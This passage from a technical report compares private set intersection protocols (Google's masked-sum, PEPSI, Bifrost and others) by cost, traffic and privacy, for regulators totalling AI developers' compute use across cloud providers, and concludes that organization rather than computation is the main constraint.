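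30,012,000 + 30,012 = 30,042,012

The middle group is the sum, 42. The querier covers the other groups with random numbers before it sends the result to the provider. Packing reduces the usage figures of 100,000 accounts from 77 MB to about 1.2 MB.

A larger test suggests that the cost grows in proportion to the length of the lists. With about a million entries on each side, a run took 776 seconds, sent 84 MB and cost 0.88 cents. Ten million entries on each side should therefore take about two hours on one core, send 0.8 GB and cost 8 cents. Without packing, the ciphertexts alone would total 7.7 GB and cost about 60 cents to send. The published reverse variant cannot use packing and sends the ciphertexts in both directions, which doubles both the data and the cost of sending it.

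Another encryption method, ElGamal, has ciphertexts of only 64 bytes. But decrypting one requires searching for the encrypted number, which is feasible only up to about 60 bits. That is enough for a usage figure, but leaves little room for the large random number needed to hide it.

The next table compares the deployed protocol with two alternatives that Ion and colleagues tested on the same kind of machine. The last column is the measured cost multiplied by 100.

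| Version | Processor time, 100,000 a side | Data | Cost | Estimate for 10 million a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed protocol | 74 s | 8.1 MB | 0.084 cents | 8 cents |
| Lattice encryption for usage figures | 47 s | 8.3 MB | 0.075 cents | 8 cents |
| Oblivious transfer instead of secret exponents | 990 s | 123 MB | 1.24 cents | $1.24 |

Of these, the version with oblivious transfer comes closest to resisting a quantum computer, and it costs about 15 times as much as the deployed protocol. Using longer keys than Google's would also raise the cost, but even a hundredfold increase in cost would come to only about $8 per run.

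### A short list against a long one

In a compute inquiry, the querier has a few identifiers, or a few hundred if it asks about many developers, while the provider has millions of accounts. Cryptographers call this the unbalanced case. The querier's short list only partly reduces the work in Google's protocol, because the provider must still mask, encrypt and send all its accounts, and the querier must then mask each one again.

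Mahdavi, Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *PEPSI*, present a protocol in which the provider's list never leaves the provider. It uses homomorphic encryption that allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied as well as added:

1. The querier encrypts its identifiers and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider compares them with its own accounts without decrypting them. Each comparison gives an encrypted 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The provider multiplies this by the account's usage and adds up the results.
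3. The provider returns the encrypted sum, and the querier decrypts it.

To make the comparison possible, both parties turn each identifier into a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with a fixed number of 1s. If that number is 2, the developer's codeword might be 1100. The provider multiplies two codewords position by position and adds up the products, which counts the 1s they share. Call this count s. The provider then calculates

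s × (s − 1) ÷ 2.

An account with the same codeword, 1100, shares two 1s with it, so the result is 1. The codeword 1010 shares one 1 and 0011 shares none, so both give 0. Real codewords are longer and contain more 1s, but the formula works the same way.

Comparing every identifier with every account would take too long, so both parties use hash functions to sort their entries into 16,384 bins and compare only entries in the same bin. With 16.8 million accounts, the fullest bin held 3,487. The encryption also handles all the bins in a single operation, which produces a subtotal for each bin. The provider hides these subtotals by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

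Mahdavi and colleagues ran Google's open-source code and PEPSI with 1,024 identifiers on the querier's side. The times below cover the server's work, including PEPSI's preparation of the long list, but not network delays. The ratio between the two methods' times is more informative than the times themselves, which depend on the machine.

| Provider's entries | Google's code | PEPSI |
|---|---|---|
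| 1.05 million | 199 s, 78 MB | 7 s, 30 MB |
| 16.8 million | 3,153 s, 1,240 MB | 77 s, 34 MB |

When the provider's list became 16 times longer, traffic grew about 16-fold in Google's protocol but only 12% in PEPSI. A provider with 10 million accounts falls within the tested range. PEPSI took no longer with 8,192 identifiers than with 1,024, because the querier fills its empty bins with dummy entries however many identifiers it has. For the same reason, a query about one developer can look the same as a query about a thousand.

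PEPSI has other advantages for totalling compute. Unlike the original intersection-sum protocol, it gives the sum to the querier. It also hides the number of matches from both parties. The querier never receives the provider's list, so it cannot store the list and decrypt it later with a quantum computer.

The random noise inside a homomorphic ciphertext can reveal something about the provider's accounts. The standard remedy is for the provider to add much more noise before returning the answer. The tested software left this step out, though Mahdavi and colleagues expect it to take almost no extra time. Their security analysis assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn extra information from it. A dishonest querier could include other companies in its query or encrypt something that is not a proper codeword. The querier sends only one message, so the approver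 described earlier could perhaps check and sign it before the provider replies, but nobody has published a security proof for this arrangement.

### What to prepare and what to renew

In Google's protocol, the provider can do most of its work before a query arrives. It can agree on the run's random string with the querier, choose its exponent and mask every identifier. It can also do most of the encryption early, because the slow part of Paillier's formula, (1 + n)^m × r^n, is r^n, which does not depend on the usage figure m. The provider can calculate the r^n values overnight and incorporate the usage figures once its billing records are complete.

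Even if they prepare in advance, both parties need new exponents and a new random string for every run. If the provider reused its exponent and the string the next quarter, the querier could see how many accounts had opened or closed, and whether the same entries had matched again. If the querier reused its exponent with the same string, the provider could tell that two queries were about the same developer.

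An updatable protocol allows some reuse between runs so that the parties only have to process what has changed. For compute totals, the saving would be small. Usage changes every month, so the provider would have to replace all the encrypted figures, including those for idle accounts, since an unchanged ciphertext would show that an account had been idle. The provider could reuse only the masked identifiers, which make up about 0.7 GB of the 0.8 GB in a run with 10 million entries on each side. Reusing them would save 5 to 6 cents in traffic, which hardly justifies letting the querier follow accounts from month to month.

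PEPSI largely avoids this choice. The querier encrypts its identifiers afresh each time, and the provider sends no list that anyone could link to an earlier one. Preparing 16.8 million entries took 1.5 seconds, so the provider can prepare them from scratch at each reporting date.

Longer preparation can make answering a query faster. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a protocol by Cong and colleagues, which took 99 seconds to prepare a list of the same length. It then answered a query in 1.2 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for PEPSI. That would suit a list that stays the same for thousands of queries. But the protocol reveals to the querier which identifiers match and cannot add up usage, so it is unsuitable for totalling compute.

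### Newer joins and larger groups

Circuit-based PSI, which also hides the matches, takes less computing time but sends more data. With a million entries on each side, the cheapest circuit-based method that Ion and colleagues considered took 121 seconds, compared with 776 for Google's protocol. But it sent 2.5 GB instead of 84 MB, which raised the price from 0.88 cents to about 20 cents. The comparison is rough because the circuit figures come from another team's machines and include transfers over a local network. They also leave out the work of adding up the values.

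The 2026 join protocol Bifrost reduces this traffic but reveals the number of matches. Chen and colleagues compared it with a circuit-based method on a server with 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processors, using one thread per party. They simulated a connection of 100 megabits per second with a round trip of 40 milliseconds.

| Data set | Circuit-based PSI | Bifrost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rows, 19 columns | 3.6 s, 7.4 MB | 1.2 s, 1.2 MB |
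| 32,561 rows, 123 columns | 33.6 s, 229 MB | 8.2 s, 34 MB |

These figures exclude preparation. In the full version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that Bifrost needed another 358 seconds and 1.8 GB to prepare for the larger join. This may not matter to companies that run many urgent joins and can prepare in the idle time between them. A regulator that wants one total per quarter gains little from a fast final step, because each total also requires the preparation.

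Chen and colleagues also tested an unbalanced join of 1,024 rows with about a million, with 100 columns of data on each side and the same simulated connection. Bifrost took 74 seconds and sent 833 MB, again excluding preparation. Suda, a protocol designed for unbalanced lists, took 171 seconds and sent 154 MB. At 8 cents per gigabyte, Suda's traffic would cost about 1 cent and Bifrost's 6 to 7 cents. Almost all of Bifrost's traffic came from the 100 columns. A compute total needs only one column, the usage figure for each account, so Bifrost would send around 40 MB after its preparation.

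Protocols for many parties can handle long lists too. *Multiparty Private Set Intersection Cardinality and Its Applications* (Gao, Trieu and Yanai, 2024) presents a protocol that counts the entries all parties have in common. For 16 parties with about a million entries each, the count took 71 seconds with help from a semi-honest cloud server and 7 seconds without one. The protocol is fast because it avoids public-key operations such as masking with secret exponents, but the parties have to trust that certain participants will not collude.

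Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MinBucket MPSI*, present a counting protocol for groups whose lists differ greatly in length. They tested it with five lists of about a million entries and five of about a thousand, using one thread and a slow 10 Mbit/s connection. The protocol took 130 seconds and sent 12.2 MB. By their measurements, the protocol by Gao and colleagues took about three times as long under the same conditions and sent 76 times as much data. The new protocol also tolerates collusion among any number of parties.

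Neither protocol would give a regulator the developer's total, because both count only entries that appear on every list and don't add up usage. Querying each provider separately is simpler, and querying ten providers takes only ten times as much work as querying one.

### Organization is the binding limit

At 8 cents a run, checking 20 developers every quarter would cost a regulator less than $7 a year per provider, or about $67 for ten providers. Each run would send 0.8 GB, which takes about a minute at 100 megabits per second. The version by Miao and colleagues, which protects against malicious parties, would cost more. With 10 million items on each side, a run might cost $1.30 and take 100 hours of processor time. A year's 80 runs would cost about $100 per provider and keep one core busy for most of the year.

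At these prices, providers have no financial reason to leave small accounts off their lists, unless they are searching for any customer above the threshold. Computing is a constraint in that search, because the ETH Zurich system would need 100 trillion comparisons for two lists of 10 million entries.

For a total about a named developer, organizing the query is harder than running it. A year of the basic runs would cost less than a few hours of one lawyer's time. But the querier and the providers have to agree on company numbers, which subsidiaries count and how to convert chip-hours into FLOP. They also need an approver they all trust.

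Google's experience also suggests that organizational difficulties matter more than processor time. Ion and colleagues write that it is "difficult to overstate the importance of simplicity" when several businesses are involved. Each company has to understand the protocol before agreeing to use it, more people need to learn it over the years, and companies are wary of new cryptography. This favors the masked-sum protocol, even though PEPSI sends far less data and reveals less. Masking with exponents is easier to explain and audit, and a regulator would save only a few cents per run by choosing PEPSI. A better reason to choose PEPSI is that the provider keeps its customer list, which its lawyers may accept more readily than sending the list out in masked form.
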